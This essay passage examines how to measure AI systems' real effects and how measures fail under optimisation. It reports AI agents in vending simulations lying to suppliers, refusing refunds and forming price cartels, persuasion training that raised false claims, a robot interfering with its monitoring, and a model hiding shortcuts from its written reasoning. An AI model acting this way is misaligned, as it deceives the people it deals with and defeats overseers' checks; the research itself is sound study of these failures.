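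METR (2026) tried to measure the effect of AI without a comparison group by surveying 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for tasks that are not very important and would have taken a long time by hand. METR's own employees, who knew about the first experiment, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents put their gain at tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Respondents to such a survey have to estimate the potential outcome they did not experience, which the developers in the first experiment got badly wrong.

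Epoch AI had AI judges estimate how long an engineer's recorded work would have taken without AI. It says the results fall short of causal evidence and are an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something else rather than doing the same work more slowly.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. In the simplest of the models that Kwa (2026) uses, if code output rises by a factor of M and researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, their total output rises by a factor of

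U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8. Kwa shows that this figure hardly changes if coding and other work are better or worse substitutes for each other than the model assumes, but it changes a great deal with the inputs. U would be 1.9 if β were 0.3 and 4.3 if β were 0.7. Developers in METR's first experiment seem to have written more lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines for the same work, which is Kwa's very rough estimate, M falls to 4.4 and U to about 2.1. Kwa's central estimate of U is 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

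METR's latest experiment, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), restores a comparison group while letting everyone use AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. METR chose the task, so participants could not withhold it. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

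This pilot covered a single task and measured how much the newer model improves on the older one. It can't show how much either adds to a person working alone. But most organisations already use AI and are usually choosing between two models.

### Advice that leaves no outcome

The developers hid AI's best work from METR by withholding tasks. Experts can also hide an AI adviser's best work by rejecting its advice. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the *selective labels problem* in a 2017 paper about decisions such as bail. A court learns whether a defendant commits another crime before trial only if the judge releases that person. If a program would have released someone the judge jailed, nobody finds out whether the program was right.

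Suppose an AI system recommends treatments for 1,000 patients. Doctors accept 900 of the recommendations, which match what they would have done anyway, and 810 of those patients do well. The doctors reject the other 100 and treat those patients their own way, and 50 of them do well. The doctors' success rate is therefore 86%. If they had followed the system every time, the rate could have been anywhere from 81%, if all the rejected recommendations had failed, to 91%, if all of them had worked. The system could be anywhere from five points worse than the doctors to five points better, and further follow-up of these patients can't narrow that range.

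The system had no effect on the 900 patients whose doctors accepted its advice, because the doctors would have given the same treatments without it. Any advantage it has must come from the cases where it disagrees with the doctors. When they reject its advice, the outcome of following it is never observed. These missing outcomes are mostly mistakes the doctors were right to prevent if the system is worse than they are, but they include the evidence that the system is superhuman if it is.

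Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial solution that relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose one judge releases 90% of defendants and another, whose defendants are similar, releases 70%. Researchers start with a list of the people the lenient judge released and remove those the program rates riskiest, until 70% of that judge's original defendants remain. They know which of the remaining people committed crimes, because the lenient judge released them all. They can then compare this group's crime rate with that of the people the strict judge released. If the group's rate is lower, the program is better than the strict judge at deciding whom to release.

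The method works only if at least one expert is willing to follow the program's advice. Someone usually is willing if the advice is only a little unusual. But if every doctor thinks a treatment is wrong, none of them will try it, so the method fails for the advice that experts understand least.

A hospital could instead toss a coin to choose the treatment whenever the doctors and the system disagree. Doctors might agree to this if they considered both treatments acceptable, but not if they thought one would harm the patient, and an ethics committee would support their refusal. The hospital could begin with small disagreements and move to larger ones as the system's record grew. That would take years, and at each step doctors would still have to accept that the system's success with smaller disagreements was a good reason to try larger ones.

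### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Following the advice can also distort the record. Suppose an AI system warns nurses when a patient is at risk of a serious infection. It gives 100 patients a 40% risk, and without treatment 40 of them would become gravely ill. Because the nurses act on the warnings, only 10 become gravely ill. A researcher who compares the forecasts with the results will conclude that the system overstated the risk fourfold, even though every forecast was accurate when the system made it and the warnings spared 30 people.

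Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave this problem its name in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Ordinarily a model's accuracy is its average error on data from some fixed source D. If people respond to the predictions, the source depends on the model. With θ for the model's settings, Z for the events and ℓ for the size of an error, the expected error is

E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

Changing the settings changes the predictions and also the events that researchers score them against.

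Sometimes no prediction can be right. Suppose the nurses treat anyone whose forecast is above 20%, and treatment lowers a patient's risk from 40% to 10%. If the system predicts 40%, the nurses treat the patient and the true risk becomes 10%. If the developers then retrain the system on these results and it predicts 10%, the nurses don't treat the patient and the true risk goes back to 40%. Every other forecast is wrong too, because the true risk is 10% whenever the forecast is above 20% and 40% otherwise.

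Mistakes of this kind are dangerous in training. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues describe models that learned from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real, but it arose because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did better than average. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit would have sent home some of the patients most at risk.

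A prediction can also make itself come true. If a system predicts that a patient has no chance of survival and the doctors stop treatment, the patient's death will count in the system's favour whether or not the forecast was sound.

Hospitals can avoid much of this by running a new system silently at first, so that researchers can score its forecasts before anyone acts on them. To learn whether the warnings help, the hospital can then show them for a randomly chosen half of the patients and compare the two groups' outcomes. This works for a system without a track record, but once doctors believe that its warnings save lives, hiding them for half the patients becomes hard to justify.

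### Three trials of AI tutors

Even a well-run randomised trial measures an AI model together with the product around it, the instructions people received, and how much they used it. In 2026 researchers published three randomised trials of AI tutors, and the results were mixed.

- In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with a tutor built on Google's Gemini raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). That would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and it is more than these pupils would typically gain in a year. Stronger pupils gained most.
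- In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, Khan Academy's lessons with an AI tutor produced small gains, much like those from its lessons without one. Oreopoulos and Low report in *One Click Away* (2026) that the pupils seldom used the tutor.
- At a US university, access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations when Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026). A student in the middle would fall to about the 36th percentile.

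These figures don't give a fair ranking of the three AI models, because the pupils, subjects, tests and teachers' roles differed. The Tennessee result is weak evidence of how well the tutor taught, because the pupils hardly opened it. A superhuman tutor would get the same result as a mediocre one if nobody used either. If a tenth of pupils use a tutor and gain 0.3 standard deviations from it, and the others are unaffected, the average effect of giving everyone access is 0.03 standard deviations.

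A head teacher deciding whether to buy an AI tutor needs to know its average effect on all pupils, including those who ignore it. Someone who wants to know how well the AI system can teach needs the effect on pupils who use it, which is harder to estimate because keen pupils choose to use it more. Both effects depend on the setting as well as the model. In Penda's Kenyan clinics, for example, the tool helped more after Penda had improved it and coached the staff.

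To credit a result to the model, researchers would have to replace the model and keep everything else the same. A school, for example, could randomly assign classes an older or a newer model, with the same interface, teachers and lesson plans. The fifth premise is therefore much easier to satisfy for a whole deployment than for the AI system inside it, and almost all the published trials test deployments.

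### Drugs that AI helped to discover

Arguments over credit are harder to settle when nobody has run a trial comparing results with and without the AI. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) counted the drugs that AI had helped to discover and that had completed human trials by the end of 2023. Of the 24 that had finished Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 (87.5%) had succeeded, compared with industry averages of about 40% to 65%. In Phase 2, which gives the first real sign of whether a drug works, 4 of 10 had succeeded, about the same as the industry average.

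Luck alone is unlikely to explain the Phase 1 figure. The 95% confidence interval for 21 out of 24 runs from about 68% to 97%, so even the lower end is above the usual range. For 4 out of 10, it runs from 12% to 74%, which is compatible with AI drugs being far better or far worse than others.

Confounding is a more serious objection. The companies that use AI choose which diseases and proteins to work on, and many have preferred proteins that scientists already understand well. Drugs that act on these proteins would be safer on average, whoever designed them. The count also includes existing drugs for which AI proposed a new use, and a drug that people have already taken is likely to pass a safety test. Small companies with one or two products may also be more willing than large ones to call a trial a success and continue development.

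The higher success rate in Phase 1 is encouraging, but the figures don't show how much of it comes from better software and how much from choosing easier problems. Defenders can plausibly answer that AI design tools aim for safe, well-behaved molecules, so they would expect more successes in Phase 1. The label "AI-discovered" also covers very different amounts of help, from finding a new use for an old drug to designing a new molecule such as rentosertib.

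A fairer comparison would be to give the same protein to two teams, one with AI and one without, as David Baker's laboratory did when it tested old and new design methods on the same targets. For drugs this would be extremely expensive, since most candidates fail and each takes years to test.

### How much AI speeds up Google DeepMind

AI companies have the same difficulty in judging their own progress. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on the model of that name, concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research and development from end to end. Decrypt reported that Google's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, and that Google credited the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

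Six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability*, cites the Financial Times as the source of the remarks.

The amount of code that AI writes shows who did the work, but AI's effect on a result depends on what would have happened without it. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives figures from the October report. The share of code changes in which AI did about three-quarters of the work or more rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. Yet about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

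The two statements may both be true. If progress gets harder each year, a laboratory could need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace, so AI would be a major factor while the index still rose steadily. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing newer work, since Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. It is equally possible that a company has reason to be cautious about self-improvement in a safety report and bold about it in a newspaper interview. Google has published nothing that would let outsiders choose between these explanations.

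Crediting a result to AI is hard partly because the shares of different causes can add up to more than the whole. Suppose more computing power doubles a laboratory's pace, help from AI raises it by half, and the two effects multiply, so the pace rises from 1 to 3. Without AI it would have been 2, so AI accounts for half of the gain. Without the extra computing power it would have been 1.5, so computing power accounts for three-quarters. The shares add up to 125%. Each effect has a definite size, but there is no single correct way to divide the credit, and either could fairly be called a major factor.

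Staff from METR, an outside organisation, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to answer this question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their findings. Scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

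If the pace doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. METR couldn't measure that number, the missing potential outcome, because there was no Anthropic without AI to observe. It used the company's earlier pace as a starting point and relied on judgment for the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The acceleration itself is reasonably well supported, at least on the well-defined tasks that the index covers, but the 80% is an informed guess that readers can't check.

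A laboratory could get better evidence by randomly assigning similar projects to its newest model or to last year's, as METR did with its fixed task. Its researchers would still have AI, so they would have less reason to drop out or hold back their best projects. The experiment would measure how much the newest model adds to the old one, but not how much AI contributes altogether. It would also slow down half the projects, which a company racing its rivals might be reluctant to do.

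## What happens when systems are rewarded for the measured result

A company that can credit good results to an AI system can use them to train the next system to produce more. The sixth premise is that results stay tied to what people want after developers start rewarding systems for them. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government tries to use it for control. *Goodhart's law* now usually refers to the broader idea that a measure tends to stop tracking what people chose it to track once they use it as a target.

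### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind the law. All four can affect even real-world outcomes such as survival or profit.

In *regressional* Goodhart, choosing a high score also means choosing good luck. Suppose a hospital buys the AI system whose patients had the best survival rate last year. Let G be how far the system's true quality is above average, and M how far its measured result is above average. If M is G plus independent luck, and both follow a bell curve, then

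expected G = M × σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_L²)

Here σ_G is the standard deviation of true quality across systems, and σ_L is the standard deviation of luck. If the two are equal, a system that measured four points above average is probably only about two points above it. Every imperfect measure has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with AI agents, still describes it as the easiest form to deal with, because the buyer can discount high scores in advance.

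*Extremal* Goodhart happens when a pattern from ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. Patients who leave hospital sooner have usually recovered sooner. But if a system makes stays as short as possible, patients will go home before they have recovered.

*Causal* Goodhart happens when somebody changes the measured result without changing the thing it used to indicate. Patients who get better rarely come back to the clinic, so a low number of return visits is a good sign. A clinic can also lower that number by making appointments harder to book, but this won't make its patients healthier.

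In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, which may not be true, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. If a hospital pays the supplier of an AI system for every patient who survives surgery, the supplier might adjust the system to recommend surgery mainly for healthy people. An AI system could also exploit a measure on its own. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged the models of its time too weak to do so deliberately, and warned that its findings might not hold for stronger ones.

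How much damage this does depends on the errors in the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the form depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose a seller's profit comes partly from good service and partly from cheating. If cheating never earns more than a few dollars, the most profitable sellers will still mostly be good ones. If it occasionally earns a fortune, the most profitable sellers will mostly be cheats, and a buyer would do better to pick someone from the middle.

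### What real results protect against

Outcomes do have an advantage over ratings, which an AI system can raise by sounding confident. The clinicians in Kenya may have earned some of their better ratings by writing longer notes, but longer notes don't keep patients alive. To improve a hospital's survival rate without falsifying records, a system has to change either what happens to patients or which patients the hospital counts.

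A system can often improve its measured result more easily by selecting easier cases than by doing better work. Suppose 1,000 people need a heart operation. Of these, 900 are fairly healthy, and 2% of them die after surgery. The other 100 are very ill, and 20% of them die with surgery and 40% without it. If a hospital operates on everyone, 38 people die, a rate of 3.8%. If it refuses the very ill, its surgical death rate falls to 2%, but 58 of the 1,000 people die.

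Outcomes also leave out a lot of what people want. A patient who survives but can never walk again counts the same in a death rate as one who goes home well. A shop's profit doesn't include what its customers, suppliers and staff may have lost.

### Surgeons with published death rates

In 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after coronary bypass operations, and it added individual surgeons' rates a year later. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not look worse than they were.

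Death rates after bypass surgery fell under the policy. *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan et al., 1994) reported that the death rate fell from 3.52% in 1989 to 2.78% in 1992, a drop of 21%. The rate adjusted for patients' recorded illnesses fell from 4.17% to 2.45%, a drop of 41%. The adjusted rate fell more because hospitals recorded their patients as sicker. Some patients probably were sicker, but hospitals also had a new reason to write down every illness. *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (Green and Wintfeld, 1995) found that the recorded share of bypass patients with chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4% in two years.

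Surgeons also became more selective about whom they operated on. When Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed Pennsylvania's heart specialists, 63% of the surgeons said they were less willing to operate on the most severely ill patients. Of the cardiologists who referred patients to them, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such cases.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied the effect on patients by comparing changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, using the records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. After publication began, bypass patients in the two states were roughly 4% to 5% healthier than before, judged by their hospital costs in the previous year. The number of operations rose, mostly among healthier patients. The researchers also followed people admitted with heart attacks, whether or not they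 had surgery, so surgeons could not exclude anyone from this group by refusing to operate. In this group, costs rose and the sicker patients did worse, with more heart failure and repeat heart attacks.

Other evidence supports publication. Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% among New York's elderly patients between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. The share of New Yorkers who went to another state for the operation fell slightly, and elderly heart attack patients became more likely to have a bypass, so Peterson and colleagues saw no sign that hospitals were turning patients away.

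These findings can be reconciled. Surgery could have become safer for those who had it while some very ill people went without, and the total number of operations could have risen even though surgeons refused some patients. The heart attack figures bear most directly on the sixth premise because they include people whom the published rates left out. They suggest that a real, carefully adjusted outcome became a worse guide to patients' welfare within a few years of its publication, even though surgeons had a professional duty to the people they refused.

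### Training models to win customers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when developers train AI models to win over an audience. A small model, either Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B, wrote two sales pitches for the same product, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all the customers, each with a different life story. El and Zou then trained the model on whichever pitch most customers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' reasons. El and Zou repeated the experiment with election candidates and simulated voters, and with news posts and simulated social media users.

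The instructions told the models to be truthful. After the models were trained, GPT-4o checked their messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories for false claims. The table gives the results for the second version of the training. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain in percentage points | False claims before training | False claims after training |
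|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows. The clearest increase was for Qwen on social media, from about 17 posts to about 49. In one post, the model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The other four increases were between 3 and 16 messages out of 1,024, so chance could explain any one of them, though it is less likely to explain all four. In the sixth row, Llama became more truthful on social media while still gaining popularity.

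The paper's abstract makes the tradeoff between sales and honesty look more regular than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. The version behind the sales figure increased deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

El and Zou also tried simulated audiences described only by facts such as age, education and income. Training for these audiences increased false sales claims by 18% on average and populist language in campaign statements by 19%. False claims in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell by about 6%. The findings on dishonest selling and populism are therefore better supported than the other two.

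Human volunteers also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

But none of these customers received a product. One trained pitch described a watch case as silicone, although silicone wasn't in the product description. A real buyer could notice the mistake on delivery and return the case. The reward in this experiment was therefore closer to a rating than to an outcome, and El and Zou accept that real users who can check the facts might discourage false claims.

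### Shops that AI runs

The San Francisco company Andon Labs scores AI agents on the money they make, which a good pitch alone won't produce. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with customers who want refunds. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. The model is told that only its final bank balance counts. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several other simulated businesses that score models mainly by accumulated economic results.

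Over five runs, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937 and GPT-5.5 with $7,524. The balances alone don't show how the models made their money. Andon Labs found out by reading the messages, and each run has 3,000 to 6,000 of them.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Andon Labs tested in February 2026, avoided paying refunds and later listed this among its successes because it had saved hundreds of dollars. Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, reports that it also won a 40% discount from a supplier by falsely claiming to be a loyal customer who bought from no one else. It was also buying from other suppliers, and it placed only one more order with that one. In a version of the test where several models compete, it organised its three rivals into a price-fixing cartel. According to Futurism, it also sold chocolate bars to desperate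 competitors at a large markup.

Later models did not improve steadily. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported no deception or attempts to gain power by Claude Opus 4.8, and less price-fixing, but also lower earnings. A month later, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that such behaviour had returned. Claude Fable 5 invented a competing offer to pressure a supplier, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so it could dictate the rival's prices. In other Andon Labs simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

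TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in a July test, Claude Opus 5 made up supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Days earlier, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, Anthropic had described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models. Both accounts could be true, since a model may behave well in general tests and badly when its instructions mention only profit.

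Whether bad behaviour made these models more money is less clear. The drop in earnings with Opus 4.8 suggests that it did. However, Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5.5 won the competitive version with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Altman has an interest in the comparison, but he was citing Andon Labs' results. Broken agreements also cannot explain the $11,182 that Opus 5 made, because it was running a machine alone. In the competitive round it finished second, with about $7,000 to GPT-5.6 Sol's $7,400.

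Andon Labs doesn't train these models, so its results show how they respond to an instruction, which in some versions told them to do whatever it takes. A model may also treat a simulation as a game, in which bluffing a supplier is no worse than bluffing at poker. These are good reasons not to assume the models would treat real customers the same way, but they are only weakly reassuring, because a real owner could give the same instruction, and a model that learns to recognise tests could behave worse outside them.

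In real shops run by AI agents, incompetence has been a much bigger problem than greed. Willison's *Project Vend* describes the first such shop, a small one in Anthropic's office that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran in 2025 with instructions to make a profit. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that its agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit and that none made a meaningful profit. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that journalists talked the agent at another shop into giving away all its stock.

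Newer agents have run larger businesses, also at a loss. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a café in Stockholm took in $5,700 in about a month and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of the spending was on set-up, but the agent also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in San Francisco, an agent called Luna dismissed a shop worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written.

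In the latest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three current models each started five online businesses with real money. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and no human help, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds, which ruled out some of the tactics from the simulations. All 15 businesses lost money.

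| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least, and a model that did nothing would have beaten it. Profit would separate a good business from an idle one over several years, but over 77 hours it mostly measured how little each model spent. Even without cheating, the ranking stopped measuring what Andon Labs wanted to know.

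### Rewarding the steps instead

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worries that machine learning makes people much better at achieving what they can measure, but only a little better at achieving what they can't. For example, it is easier to train a system to persuade people than to help them work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. In his scenario, measured and real outcomes improve together at first. Later, systems find ways to raise the numbers without helping people, and people correct the worst cases by adding more measures, which have the same weakness. People gradually lose influence over where society is going. Christiano also warns of a more sudden failure, in which many systems that have learned to seek influence stop serving people at about the same time.

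The main alternative to rewarding a system for its final result (*outcome-based supervision*) is to reward it for steps that people approve of (*process-based supervision*). Ought argues that a system can't game a measure that nobody uses to train it. If people understand what every part of a system does and why, they don't need to find a measure that captures everything they care about. In Ought's example, a system reviewing research on iron supplements would search for studies, check whether each one was randomised and involved similar patients, discard the poor ones and summarise the rest. People could inspect and correct any of these steps without waiting to see who became healthier.

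Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a version of this idea into a training method in *MONA*. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action at step t for everything that follows it:

r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + …

The system can therefore learn to take a strange early step because it leads to a higher reward later, even if nobody understands why it works. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval, a_t:

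r_t + a_t

The overseer's approval reflects how useful the step looks for the future, so the system can still learn to plan ahead. But it learns only plans that make sense to the overseer, because later results never change the reward for an earlier step.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write weak tests that its program would easily pass. MONA prevented this because the model received little approval for weak tests when it wrote them. In a simpler experiment, a simulated robot learned to interfere with the monitoring under ordinary training, and MONA prevented that too. Both experiments were small and designed to have a loophole, so they show that the method can work but give little evidence of how often it would be needed. MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step.

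The first of two serious replies is that approving each step limits a system to plans people can follow. A grandmaster who approved or rejected every move would have kept chess engines close to grandmaster level. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method can reduce performance somewhat, which is a serious drawback for superhuman systems.

The other reply is that people can reward the wrong thing in a process as well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) gives an example. Google had a penalty for taking shortcuts, and in one training run it accidentally applied that penalty to the reasoning a model wrote before answering. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who watched only the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google therefore does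 not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, which keeps the reasoning useful as evidence.

This example is stronger evidence against rewarding a written account of the process than against checking the process itself. MONA's overseer approves actions, such as the tests a model has written, and a model can't hide an action by leaving it out of its reasoning. But the model can still mislead the overseer about an action's purpose, so checking the process moves the risk of gaming from the outcome measure to the overseer.

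Commercial pressure may lead developers to train systems on final results anyway. Ought concedes that training a whole system on one final measure will almost always improve that measure, and that image and language systems moved from structured designs to this kind of training because it worked better. A commenter on the essay doubted Ought's hope that process-based systems would preserve themselves, because whoever runs one would be under strong pressure to train it on the final result. Ought hopes, more modestly, that people will switch to process-based systems for the most dangerous uses if the methods are ready by the time trouble starts.

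### Training, choosing and advertising

Training puts the most pressure on a measure because it can adjust billions of a model's settings in whatever direction raises the score. Choosing among finished models puts much less pressure on it. If a hospital picks the best of 10 systems whose scores follow a bell curve, the winner will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000 would score about 3.2 above it. The hospital may pick a system that was lucky or that turns difficult patients away, but its choice doesn't create new ways of cheating.

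The difference between choosing systems by a measured result and training them on it shrinks over time. If every hospital buys the system with the best survival rate, developers will try to raise that rate in the next version, and many rounds of choosing begin to work like slow training. Similarly, nobody trained New York's surgeons on their death rates, but the surgeons expected patients and colleagues to use those rates to choose among them.

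Developers' publicity affects the published score more than it affects the system itself. A company can report only its best result, or test its own model under more favourable conditions than its rivals' models. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) complains that developers publish programming scores with very little information about the instructions, tools and number of attempts behind them. Going by published scores alone, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 looked like the best programming agent in September, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Fable 5.1, but Marie does not believe that ranking.

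An outsider can partly correct for publicity by repeating the test under equal conditions. If developers have trained their models on similar tests, though, the evaluator needs work the developers haven't seen. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models that lead its index of benchmark results. Training aimed at benchmarks could explain the gap, but so could real work being harder than benchmarks.

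### Measures outside the reward

The simplest protection is to leave some measures out of the reward. A company could train a sales agent on profit and separately count returned goods, complaints and unpaid refunds. If profit rises while the other figures stay steady, the agent is probably selling better, but if complaints rise too, the company should check how it is selling. Dranove and colleagues did much the same by following all heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery.

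A held-back measure loses some of its independence each time developers use it. If they discard every version that causes too many complaints, they select for agents that cause few, which may treat customers well or may make it hard to complain. A developer can slow this loss by keeping several such measures, looking at them rarely, and letting an outside body hold at least one. This approach also requires people to think of the right measure in advance.

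Measuring for longer helps when the damage from cheating is delayed. A dishonest seller may do well for a month but lose customers over a year. But the simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 ends on a date the model can plan around. Under its instructions, unrealised profits don't count, so in the final week a customer's goodwill adds nothing to its score. A real business can avoid this by never announcing a final day. It then has to wait longer for results that are harder to credit to one system, and some harms appear too late to correct.

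Using long-term results is also riskier in training than in measurement, because training on them rewards plans that unfold over many steps. Farquhar and colleagues shorten the period over which a system learns from results. A developer could combine this approach with long-term measurement by training a system on steps that people approve, then leaving it unchanged and judging it by what happens over several years.

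Auditors look for misconduct directly. Suppose a run of 5,000 messages contains 20 false claims, and an auditor reads 100 messages chosen at random. The auditor has about a 33% chance of seeing at least one false claim, and would have to read about 700 messages to raise that chance to 95%. A shop could feasibly do this, and AI systems can do much of the reading if they are independent of the one they check.

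An audit works only if the auditor can recognise the offence. An auditor can easily expose an invented quote from a supplier, because it won't be in the record. But if a highly persuasive agent sells someone a product they don't need, and every sentence it writes is true, the auditor has to decide whether the customer chose freely. The sale doesn't show whether they did, and even a satisfied customer may not know.

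## Rare accidents and how much experience is needed to rule them out

The seventh premise is that people can survive all the mistakes they make while finding out how good a system is. A customer can survive buying a useless product from a persuasive AI agent, but some mistakes kill people. Society survives fatal car crashes and can count how often they happen, which it can't do with a disaster that could happen only once. But fatal crashes are so rare that a dangerous system can go a long time without one.

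### The rule of three

Suppose a driverless car has the same small chance p of a fatal crash in every mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical *rule of three*, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. A surgical robot with no deaths in its first 100 operations could still have a death rate of 3%.

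*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research organisation RAND, does this calculation for driverless cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

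Even 275 million miles is optimistic, because the fleet must drive that far without a single death. Human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance, so an equally safe fleet would have only a 5% chance of passing the test. A fleet with half their death rate would have a 22% chance.

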